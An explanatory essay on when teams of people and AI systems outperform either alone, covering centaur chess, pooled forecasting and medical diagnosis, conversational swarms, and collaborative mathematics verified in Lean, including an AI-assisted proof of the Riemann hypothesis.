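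Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a large freestyle tournament in 2005 under the name ZackS. ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005) gives their American ratings as 1685 and 1381. One grandmaster they knocked out was rated 2542. By the standard formula, a player rated 857 points below his opponent should score less than one point in a hundred games. By then, even the best human players could not keep up with the best engines. ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005) reports that in the same month as the tournament, Hydra, a chess supercomputer, beat the world number seven, Michael Adams, by 5.5 to 0.5.

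The scores in the main stage, from ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), show how well ZackS did against machines:

| Entry | Who or what played | Score out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| ZackS | Two amateurs, several engines, three ordinary computers | 6.5 |
| Dieb Fritz | Engines on a fast server, with no human intervention | 5 |
| Ares01 | Hydra on 32 processors, with some human intervention | 4 |
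| Zor_Champ | Hydra on 16 processors, with no human intervention | 3.5 |

Dieb Fritz is the most useful comparison because it ran versions of Fritz and Shredder, the two engines ZackS mainly used, on faster hardware. Ares01 is less informative because its operators had installed a new, barely tested version of Hydra two days before the event.

Cramton and Stephen usually picked three or fewer promising moves, either from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each explored different continuations, and when one found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations. They knew from long practice which kinds of position each engine misjudged. Stephen had run more than 10,000 engine games on the tournament's server.

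The human players also directed the engine's search. An engine of that time searched a limited number of moves ahead and could miss a disaster just beyond that limit, a weakness known as the horizon effect. A person who suspected trouble could play the moves out on the board and restart the engine from the later position. The engine then searched further along that line, which left less time for other lines.

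Sometimes they overruled the engines. In the deciding game of the final, against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, almost every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first. The players moved their queen instead, because Dobrov would then have to misplace his own queen to advance his central pawns. A few moves later Fritz still rated Dobrov's position slightly better, but ZackS won. Some of the human contribution came before the game, when Stephen prepared the opening, including a move he had found in a recent correspondence game.

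Dobrov and the other grandmasters also had engines, and helpers if they wanted them, but they probably lacked the amateurs' experience of handling engines. Chess knowledge was still useful. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) notes that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers, and that one of them, using a weaker machine, outclassed Dieb Fritz. ZackS won the final with one win and three draws, so the tournament is better evidence that centaurs could beat unattended engines than that amateurs made better centaurs than grandmasters did.

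### As the engines improved

The advantage did not last long. A team "driven by the program Hydra" won the next tournament, in 2006 (ChessBase, *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament*, 2006). Four of the eight finalists that year were engines playing alone, compared with one of the eight quarter-finalists the year before.

*Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that the engine Rybka, running unattended on 32 processors, came first among 112 entries in the main stage of the sixth tournament. ZackS finished 54th. Engines playing alone took five of the ten places in the final, but about half of the entrants were letting their engines play automatically, so centaurs and engines qualified at about the same rate. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka, won the final as a centaur.

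Sujay Jagannathan, who operated the unattended engine, had also reached the previous final, where he finished second to last. He attributed his improvement to better opening preparation, fewer bugs and some luck. People were still affecting the result, but they were doing more of their work before the game. In 2017 an engine won a freestyle tournament with a $20,000 prize fund, and the best centaur came third.

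Correspondence chess gives people much more time to contribute. Arno Nickel, the correspondence grandmaster who wrote the 2007 report, beat Hydra twice and drew the third game in a match that lasted many months. His best rating in ordinary chess was only 2128, hundreds of points below that of Adams, whom Hydra had beaten easily. Today players in leading correspondence events are allowed to use engines, and the great majority of their games end in draws, so any human contribution is hard to see. Perhaps people no longer add anything, or perhaps both sides now play so well that even a better move rarely changes the result. Everyone in these events has an engine, but the same engines don't also play alone, so there is no comparison that would settle the question.

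*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, calls for that comparison. Following a meta-analysis of human–AI combinations by Vaccaro and colleagues, it separates synergy from augmentation, where the machine only improves the person's play. Almost anyone with a modern engine achieves augmentation. The review argues that the human contribution can move from judging positions to managing increasingly independent machines, so the history of centaur chess is neither a simple success nor a simple failure. That seems right as history, but a manager who chooses an engine and then leaves it alone adds much less during the game than Cramton and Stephen did.

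### When to follow the weaker player

A weaker player can improve a stronger one's moves only if the weaker player knows something the stronger one doesn't and the team recognises when this is the case. Suppose a person and an engine disagree 100 times, the person is right 30 times and the engine 70 times, and every mistake is equally serious. Whoever makes the final decision sides with the person in 24 of the 30 cases where the person is right, and in 14 of the 70 where the engine is right. The team then makes 20 mistakes, whereas the engine alone would make 30.

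If the engine improves until the person is right in only 2 of 100 disagreements, a team with the same skill at choosing between their moves will gain from overruling the engine fewer than 2 times and lose by it almost 20 times. The team would do better ignoring the person, even though the person still knows something useful. In this example, the person stops helping once they are right in fewer than 20 of 100 disagreements.

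In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) simulated teams of a person and an engine. Maia, a program trained on human games, stood in for the person and played like a strong amateur. Its partner, Leela, had learned only by playing against itself. When the two picked different moves, a third program, the manager, chose between them. Each team played 1,000 games against the engine Stockfish, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

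When the partners were about equally strong, Maia alone scored 40 per cent and Leela 35 per cent. Choosing between them at random gave a score in between, so variety alone did not help. With a strong version of Stockfish as manager, the team scored only up to 50 per cent, although Stockfish would have scored 94 per cent choosing its own moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein suspect that it picked moves that would be good if a strong player continued the game, when Maia and Leela had to continue it. A manager trained only on the results of games did better, at 54 per cent, even though it was given only the position, not the two suggested moves.

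The researchers then kept Maia the same and gave it stronger partners. At the smallest difference in strength, both kinds of manager still beat Leela alone, but at the larger differences neither did. An "oracle", which played out both suggestions against a copy of the actual opponent before choosing, still produced large gains. Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that even very unequal teams have considerable potential for synergy, but the weaker member's valuable moves become rare and hard to identify.

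The oracle probably makes that potential look larger than it is. A manager who can see how the game will go benefits from a second option, even from an adviser who understands very little, but no real manager has such foresight. The experiment also used no people, and Leela chose its moves without searching ahead, which made it much weaker than a normal engine. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the explanation of why centaurs lost their advantage than for any estimate of how much people could still add.

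Researchers disagree about what a centaur player needs to know. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch earlier found no correspondence between how well people played in ordinary tournaments and how well they did as centaurs, and concluded that centaurs need a different set of skills. Shoresh and Loewenstein agree that the manager need not be the best player. But the trained manager in their simulation learned to pay more attention to pieces under attack without being taught the rules, and they suspect that a centaur who knew no chess would fail. Both views fit ZackS, whose members were modest players but knew the game and their engines well.

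### Outside the chessboard

One objection to drawing general lessons from this history is that the rules of chess never change, both players see the whole board, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. An engine can also play itself millions of times and learn from the results. Few jobs are like this, so people may keep a useful role in other work for much longer.

The most likely reason is that people may have information the machine lacks, as when a physician knows something that is not in the patient's file. In chess, the player and the engine see the same board. The physician loses this advantage if she can type in what she knows, but people do not always know which of their observations matter. People may also keep an advantage where practice is slow or expensive, or where conditions change so that old results become a poor guide. People would also still have to choose the team's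 goals.

Machines can also have blind spots in closed games. Shoresh and Loewenstein describe an experiment in which researchers trained a program to beat a superhuman Go program, then found that people could easily beat the new program. A machine can therefore be far stronger than people overall and still make mistakes that a person would avoid. To help during a game, however, a human partner would have to notice that the machine had reached a blind spot.

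A good suggestion is easier to notice when it can be checked quickly, but in chess the value of a move may not become clear until thirty moves later. Shoresh and Loewenstein also cite research in which groups of people voted down a correct answer that one member had found, because the others could not easily verify it. If a team can test each idea before using it, it can reasonably listen to a member who is usually wrong, since a bad suggestion wastes only the time needed to test it.

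## Forecasting and medical diagnosis: pooling the judgements of people and models

Nobody can test a forecast before the event, and doctors often have to treat a patient before they can be sure of the diagnosis. A team that faces such questions can't simply try each member's idea and keep the one that works. But it can average numerical forecasts without deciding who is right, whereas chess partners who disagree have to choose one move.

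### Why averaging stops helping

Suppose *n* people estimate next month's sales of a product. None of them tends to guess too high or too low, and each has a typical error of *s*, meaning that their squared error averages *s*². This average is called the variance. The correlation *r* measures how closely any two people's errors are related. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both people always make the same error.

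The error of the average is the sum of everyone's errors divided by *n*. Squaring that sum produces *n* terms in which somebody's error multiplies itself, each worth *s*² on average. It also produces *n*(*n* − 1) terms in which two different people's errors multiply each other, each worth *rs*² on average. Dividing by *n*² gives

variance of the average = [*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

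As the group grows, (1 − *r*)/*n* shrinks towards zero but *r* does not change. With *s* = 10 and *r* = 0.3, the average of ten people's judgements has a variance of 100 × (0.3 + 0.07) = 37, so its typical error is about 6.1. A hundred people reduce this only to about 5.5, and a million would hardly reduce it further, because the variance cannot fall below 30.

A second group that makes different mistakes helps much more. If two very large groups each have a variance of 30 and their errors are independent, their average has a variance of 15 and a typical error of about 3.9. This is the argument for combining people and machines. Doctors who trained in similar hospitals may share certain mistakes, and so may models that learned from similar text, but the doctors' mistakes could differ from the models'. The two groups' errors are unlikely to be completely independent, since models learn from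 what people write. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of the average would be about 4.7.

Averaging also does not remove a bias that everyone shares. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The pooled forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but in some highly consequential areas they were systematically wrong.

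### How a weaker judge can help

The formula assumes that all judges are equally accurate. Suppose instead that one judge has a typical error of 5 and another 10, and that their errors are independent. A plain average of the two has a typical error of about 5.6, which is worse than the better judge alone. Giving the better judge 80 per cent of the weight and the weaker one 20 per cent reduces the typical error to about 4.5, which is better than the better judge alone.

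In general, with the right weights, the pair beats the better judge whenever the correlation between their errors is below *a*/*b*, where *a* is the better judge's typical error and *b* is the weaker judge's. In the example, that limit is 0.5. If the better judge is a machine that improves until its typical error is 2, the limit falls to 0.2. Even if the errors were independent, adding the weaker judge would then reduce the typical error only from 2 to about 1.96.

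The same thing happened to the human partner in chess as engines improved. A forecasting team has an easier task than a human-engine chess team did, however, because it does not need to recognise when its weaker member is right. It still needs a track record to work out how much weight to give each member, and if it gets the weights badly wrong, it may do worse than its best member.

### Physicians and language models on 2,133 cases

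The best evidence that people and models make different mistakes comes from medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Physicians, from trainees to senior doctors, had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most probable diagnoses. The physicians and models answered separately, and a program then combined their answers.

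Diagnoses cannot be averaged, so the program used a points system. It first matched every answer to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for one disease counted as the same answer. A diagnosis then earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The program multiplied these points by a weight that reflected the accuracy of the person or model that made the list. Suppose a physician lists pulmonary embolism first and pneumonia second, while a model lists asthma, then pericarditis, then pulmonary embolism. With equal weights, pulmonary embolism gets 1⅓ points in total and asthma gets 1, so pulmonary embolism comes first on the combined list.

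The researchers gave each model its own weight but gave all the physicians the same one, because many physicians had diagnosed only a few cases. They calculated the weights from a fifth of the cases and tested them on the other four fifths, so that the answers used to set the weights could not inflate the test results.

Mixed groups did better than groups of only physicians or only models, even though the models were strong on their own. Four of the five models beat the average physician, and all five pooled beat 85 per cent of physicians. Adding one physician still improved every model. Adding either of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

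Zöller and colleagues also counted how often physicians and models each named a correct diagnosis that the other had missed. The correct diagnosis was absent from the model's list in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A single physician named it in 30 to 38 per cent of those cases, usually ranking it first, so one physician could supply the missing diagnosis in about a tenth to a fifth of all cases. Physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49 per cent of cases, and the models named it in 31 to 51 per cent of these.

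The models also agreed with one another more than they agreed with physicians, especially when both answers were wrong. Copies of a single model would presumably agree even more. The medical vocabulary contains more than 83,000 disorders, so there are many possible wrong answers, and a physician and a model seldom gave the same one. When both listed the correct diagnosis, it received points from both lists.

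Groups of five physicians made up for the misses of these models more often than the models made up for theirs. The groups missed the correct diagnosis in only 22 per cent of cases, and a model could supply it in 17 to 32 per cent of those. When a model missed the diagnosis, the five physicians supplied it in 55 to 65 per cent of cases.

The gains may be smaller in a hospital. The platform's editors may have preferred instructive cases and left out very rare and very ordinary problems, and Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement they measured as an upper bound for clinical practice. Two of them co-founded the platform and have a financial interest in it. The models are also old. Physicians helped the weakest model most and the strongest least, so they would probably add less to a model from 2026. But the physicians in the study could read only what the models read, and a doctor who meets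 the patient may know more.

### Why advice often fails where pooling works

A much larger body of research seems to point the other way. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference in Hedges' *g*, which expresses a gap between two averages as a multiple of the spread in the scores, was −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combinations did considerably better than people alone, by 0.64, but adding people often made the AI's results worse.

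Results varied greatly between experiments, and much depended on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Tasks that involved choosing between fixed options showed a loss of 0.27. Those that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

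These findings are compatible with the medical study because the two kinds of team worked differently. In more than 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person received the AI's output and then made the final decision. Zöller and colleagues pooled independent answers by a fixed rule, and no physician could overrule a model.

Taking advice well is a separate skill. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people who saw the AI's answer 69 per cent. In a test on pictures of birds by the same experimenters, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI alone 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. A likely explanation is that people who know a subject well also know when to ignore advice about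 it. Someone who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding whether to accept an AI's answer that differs from their own.

Advice can also reduce the independence that makes pooling work. If a doctor reads the model's diagnosis before forming her own, she may adopt its mistake, making their errors more correlated. Models don't always make the best use of advice either. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, researchers showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median forecast of a human crowd and let them revise their own forecasts. The models' accuracy improved by 17 to 28 per cent, but averaging the human and machine forecasts would have been more accurate.

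Advice from a language model may still help people forecast. In *AI-augmented predictions*, 991 people answered six forecasting questions, and each could consult a language model. Those who had a frontier model were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than a control group, which had a less advanced one. This is a large benefit, but we cannot tell from it whether they were more accurate than a good model would have been by itself.

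If a person and a machine disagree on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a review is fake, their answers cannot be averaged and a vote is tied. Always following the more accurate of the two does only as well as that member alone. To do better, the team needs more information, such as how confident each member is. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) considers a task in which language models surpass people at predicting the results of neuroscience studies. It sets two conditions for a team to beat both its members. They must make different mistakes, and each must tend to be more accurate when more confident. The team should then follow a person who is 95 per cent sure over a machine that is 55 per cent sure, even if the machine is usually more accurate.

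Another solution is to ask a third judge. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a person and an AI decide independently, and a second person decides only if they disagree. If all three are right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the first two agree in 68 per cent of cases, and the procedure is right in almost 90 per cent. Berger and colleagues found it more accurate than majority votes among people, with less human work. But the procedure can beat a majority of people and still be less accurate than the AI alone. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and each person 70 per cent, the same calculation gives about 87 per cent, so the AI should decide alone.

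People might become better at using advice if they had a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis. In a typical experiment, participants answered about 30 questions in one session and got no feedback on which of their answers were right. Only ten papers included any conditions with feedback. Where the AI explained its answers but participants got no feedback, the combination of person and AI did worse than its better member by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback it did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range around that figure includes zero. No experiment had compared feedback with no feedback directly, so some other difference between the experiments may be responsible. Still, it makes sense that explanations are of little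 use to someone who never learns whether they are reliable. A radiologist who uses the same program for years and hears how her patients fared might do much better than the people in these experiments.

### Forecasting in 2026

Forecasting is a good test of whether people still add anything to the best machines, because the questions are new and the answers eventually become known. The website Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems compete on about fifty questions, such as who will win an election. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 contest and an AI came third. De Neufville, who works with the company that makes that AI, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a bot named laertes was leading the summer contest on 20 August. When the contest ended in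 September, AI systems had taken the top two places, and the news agency AFP reported in October that no AI had won before. Luck matters a good deal in a contest with fifty questions, so one win does not prove that the winner is the best forecaster.

A separate Metaculus study, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), compares the pooled forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of the ten best bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is far too little to distinguish from luck. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. If the bots had given it 50 per cent, a lead of 0.26 points would mean that the professionals gave it 50.1 per cent. A year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points, which corresponds to 61 per cent against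 50.

The best individual forecasters were still people. When Wilson ranked everyone separately, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, compared with nine of the top ten in spring. Wilson also pooled all 274 bots, and this team lost to the professionals by about 12 points. The extra members should have done no harm if all the bots had been equally good, but hundreds were poor forecasters, and a pool that gives them the same weight as the ten best will follow the majority.

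Other evidence suggests that people and AI systems are close in accuracy. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, concerns a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. A pseudonymous analysis in *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026), notes that the test gives forecasters the current market price on questions from prediction markets. Dominus found that none of 527 forecasters reliably beat this price and 442 scored worse than it. The best AI and the median superforecaster came closest. If both stay near the market price, their scores and errors will be similar for a reason that has little to do with their own judgement.

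Combining two equally accurate teams can still improve their forecasts. If both have the same typical error, averaging their forecasts reduces it by about 13 per cent when their errors have a correlation of 0.5, but by only 2.5 per cent when the correlation is 0.9. The correlation between professionals and bots may well be high, because they draw on much of the same news and professionals can consult models. The Metaculus comparison measures the teams' relative accuracy, so it does not show whether they make the same mistakes.

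*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report by Bridgewater AIA Labs, provides a more direct test. It describes a system that searches the news, makes several forecasts of the same event, and uses a supervising agent to reconcile them. On questions from busy prediction markets, the system was less accurate than the market consensus, but combining the two was more accurate than the consensus alone. The system's forecasts evidently contained information that the market had not taken into account. This is close to the ideal comparison between people alone and people combined with models, although traders can use models too.

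Good Judgment, a company that sells the forecasts of superforecasters, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* for using superforecasters and AI together. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic of pooling supports it as long as the errors of the people and the AI differ enough. The review *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting* also supports using both, because it finds that AI does worse than people where data are scarce or the situation is complex. The results of 2026 make this harder to believe for ordinary questions on politics and economics, though it may still hold for other kinds. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks that AI now equals or beats the best people at traditional questions, but he counts conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, among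 the remaining challenges.

Mixed teams therefore probably still forecast slightly better than the best machines alone, but the advantage is likely to shrink. Measuring it would require combining the forecasts of the ten professionals and the ten bots, using weights fixed in advance, and scoring the result against the bots' own forecast on the same questions.

### Rosenberg's conversational swarms

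A more basic limitation of averaging is that it works only when the answers are numbers or come from a list. A company that wants a plan for entering a new market cannot get one by averaging. It can hold a discussion, but a conversation works best with about four to seven people, and in a group of twenty most members spend nearly all their time listening. *Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes a system meant to let hundreds of people talk at once. In Cui and Yasseri's terms, this is a move from the wisdom of crowds to collective intelligence proper.

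The system, called Thinkscape, divides a large group into small ones that talk in parallel. Each small group includes a "surrogate agent", a language model that follows the conversation, picks out the main points, and passes them to the surrogates in other groups, which present them to their own members. A good argument can spread to every group, while someone who talks too much can dominate only their own. The design was inspired by schools of fish, in which each fish reacts to its neighbours and a warning spreads through the whole school. In the hybrid version, every group also has a "contributor agent" that brings in facts.

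Rosenberg reports four studies of the system:

| Task | People in each group | Result with the system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the gumballs in a jar | About 240 | 12% error | 55% for the average person, 25% for pooled survey answers |
| IQ test | 35 | IQ of 128 | 100 for the median member, 115 for pooled answers |
| Thinking of new uses for surplus objects | 75 | Most participants preferred it and found it more productive | One large chat room |
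| Choosing fantasy baseball teams, weekly for ten weeks | 25 | 73rd percentile | 50th percentile for the average member |

The gumball result suggests how conversation might improve on averaging. If the 240 people had made independent errors of about 55 per cent, with no shared bias, their average should have been off by less than 4 per cent. It was off by 25 per cent, so people must have tended to err in the same direction. Averaging more guesses would not correct that, but one person who explains how to count a layer and multiply might change many minds. Conversation can also spread a bad method, and we can't learn how often that happens from a single kind of task with a known answer.

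Rosenberg writes that collective intelligence should aim to outperform every participant, not just the median one. The results are weaker by that standard, because they compare the group with typical members and don't show that it beat its best one. About one person in 32 has an IQ of 128 or more, so if the participants resembled the general population, a group of 35 would usually include about one person who could match the group's score. In the baseball study, a result at the 73rd percentile leaves about a quarter of the competition ahead.

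Only the baseball study included agents that contributed facts. In that study, 87 per cent of participants agreed that these agents had made their decisions stronger, but that is an opinion. The reported scores do not include a team chosen by an AI alone, so it is unclear whether an AI with the same statistics would have done better than the 25 fans, or much worse.

Rosenberg also has a commercial interest. His company, Unanimous AI, makes the system, and its researchers helped test it, working with Carnegie Mellon University researchers in two of the studies. This is no reason to dismiss the results, but it makes replication by researchers with no financial stake in the system more valuable.

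His claim that the method may lead to collective superintelligence depends partly on his definition of the term, which is a group that solves complex problems better than any of its members, human or AI. This is synergy, a much lower standard than Bostrom's. A group with an IQ of 128 has done as well as one fairly clever person on one kind of test.

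## Mathematics: people, language models and proof checkers

Mathematicians can check a proof as soon as it is written, without waiting for events as forecasters must. Until recently, checking was slow and only experts could do it. Computers can now check any proof written in a suitable formal language, which has changed how large a mathematical team can be and who can join it.

### Twenty-seven people and 800 comments

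In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a research problem together in public. He chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved it in 1991 using advanced techniques from another branch of mathematics, and Gowers wanted an elementary proof.

The theorem concerns a kind of noughts and crosses in many dimensions. In the simplest hard case, each cell of an *n*-dimensional board is a string of *n* digits, all of them 1, 2 or 3, so there are 3ⁿ cells. A line is the set of three cells produced by taking a string with a wildcard *x* in one or more places and replacing every *x* with 1, then 2, then 3. For example, 1*x*3*x* gives the line 1131, 1232, 1333. Without completing a line, a player can mark at most 6 of the 9 cells in two dimensions, 52 of 81 in four, and 450 of 729 in six,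 or 67, 64 and 62 per cent of the board. The theorem is that this maximum share falls towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, and that the same is true with any fixed number of digits.

The discussion opened on 1 February. Gowers asked people to post small, unfinished ideas instead of working on them alone for weeks. After 37 days he announced that the problem was probably solved. He and Michael Nielsen later counted 27 contributors and about 800 substantial comments. The contributors included a schoolteacher and the Fields medallist Terence Tao.

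Nobody assigned the work. In the main discussion, on Gowers's blog, people looked for a general proof. Tao ran a parallel discussion on his own blog about small boards, where people used computers to help find numbers such as 450. Others kept a wiki so that newcomers didn't have to read the whole discussion. The final proof followed a different strategy from the one Gowers had first suggested, so even the person who chose the problem had not foreseen how it would be solved. The group published the proof under the name D. H. J. Polymath.

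Gowers found the process much faster than ordinary research, but it would have been hard to expand to more people. If all 27 participants read all 800 comments, there would be 21,600 readings. Ten times as many people, writing at the same rate, would need a hundred times as many readings. Someone competent also had to check each claim, so a stranger's comment, good or bad, took up the experts' time. Several later Polymath projects stopped without solving their problems, and the first is famous partly because it succeeded. No one knows whether the group did better than its best member would have alone, since Gowers or Tao might have found a proof in a year or two.

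### Twenty-two million implications

Tao started a very different sort of collaboration, the Equational Theories Project, in September 2024. It dealt with laws such as *x* ∗ *y* = *y* ∗ *x*, the commutative law, where ∗ can be any operation that combines two things into one. The project took the 4,694 simplest laws, those that use the operation at most four times, and set out to determine, for every ordered pair, whether the first law implies the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

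An operation that obeys one law and breaks another shows that the first does not imply the second. For example, rock, paper, scissors can be used to show that commutativity does not imply associativity. Let *a* ∗ *b* be the winner when *a* plays *b*, with *a* ∗ *a* = *a*. The order of the players does not matter, so the operation is commutative. It is not associative, because (rock ∗ paper) ∗ scissors is scissors, while rock ∗ (paper ∗ scissors) is rock.

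A single small table like this can refute many implications. If it obeys 100 of the laws and breaks the other 4,594, it refutes 459,400 of them. The participants' programs searched through huge numbers of small tables and refuted most of the false implications this way. Proving some true implications also establishes many others, because if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Automated theorem provers, programs that search for a proof by trying logical steps at high speed, found many of the implications in these chains. Language models played only a small part, mostly by helping people write code.

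The project settled nearly all the questions within weeks. The rest took months because people had to invent new kinds of counterexample, some of which were infinite and so could not be found by searching through finite tables. The project finished its last formal proof in April 2025.

The work was easy to divide because each question could be answered separately. Participants could take a batch from a public list without consulting anyone working on another. They had to submit every result as a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step, and the project's software checked it automatically. If a proof passed, the organisers could use it without knowing anything about the person or program that produced it.

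Most of the individual questions were not hard, but at one minute each they would have kept one person busy for about 180 working years. The achievement was therefore more a matter of completing a large volume of routine work than of individual genius. Unlike in Polymath, experts did not have to spend time on contributions from strangers.

### How a proof checker works

The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, only a computer can check a proof in this much detail. Lean treats a proof of "if P then Q" as a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. For example, a proof that the square of every even number is even can turn a proof that 6 is even into a proof that 36 is even. Lean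 would reject a proof that 7 is odd as input because it has the wrong type.

A small program called the kernel makes these checks. The proof can come from a student, a search program or a language model, however unreliable, because the kernel examines only the finished steps. Once the kernel accepts a theorem, anyone can build on it. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors, according to Hales.

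Without a checker, mistakes accumulate. If each step of an argument independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, an argument of 1,000 steps has only about a 37 per cent chance of containing no mistakes. With 10,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Teams of AI agents that pass unchecked work to one another have the same problem. A checker catches each bad step at once, and somebody tries again. If half of all attempts at a step fail, 1,000 steps will take about 2,000 attempts, but the finished argument will still contain no mistakes. The failed attempts use some computing time, whereas in Polymath they took up the attention of everybody who read them.

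This calculation assumes that somebody knows which 1,000 steps to attempt. A checker accepts a true lemma whether or not it is useful. In Bostrom's terms, a checker lets a coordinator verify the pieces of a problem, but someone still has to work out how to divide the problem into pieces.

The checker also does not test whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, but a person has to notice this. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code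 does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for most research. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and was about 500,000 lines long. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Both projects formalised arguments that people had already found.

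### Alpöge, Claude and the zeta function

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for numbers *s* greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every *s* at which the function is zero has a real part of exactly ½. This would imply that a known formula gives the number of primes up to *x* with an error not much larger than √*x*.

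Anthropic's model Claude had tried the problem earlier in 2026 and failed. In August Anthropic reported that the attempt had unexpectedly produced a result on a related question. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, it raised a lower bound concerning the function's zeros from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, helped to examine the result.

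On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis, along with a generalisation to a wider family of functions. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reproduces much of the announcement. Its timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published a result that Alpöge built on, to 16 November. That is 41 days, about as long as Polymath took.

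Alpöge says that he saw how to combine two ideas that worked in a much simpler setting and guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem, and that Claude "far outpaced" him from there. The proof adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov used on an analogous problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that there are few points of some kind, Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial of degree *D* that has a zero repeated at least *m* times at each of them. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so there are at most *D*/*m* points, and a large *m* gives a strong bound. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. The new proof imitates the repetition with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested using about √*X* lifts for a sum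 over the numbers up to *X*. Alpöge has said that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics this part requires.

He published the proof only as Lean code, with a short note outlining the argument. Experts could not understand the outline, and one said in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the formalisation was "the only reason to take this seriously". A group without a proof checker, such as Polymath, would probably have ignored the proof.

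### A day of checking

The code was 17 million lines long. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day, after answering four questions.

They first checked whether the formal statement was the right one. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had already added it to Mathlib as part of the work described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), and experts had vetted it. Next, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem the code proves matches Mathlib's statement word for word. Finally, several proof checkers written by different programmers checked the proof itself. They used an exported copy that could not run any code, in case the original files contained something malicious.

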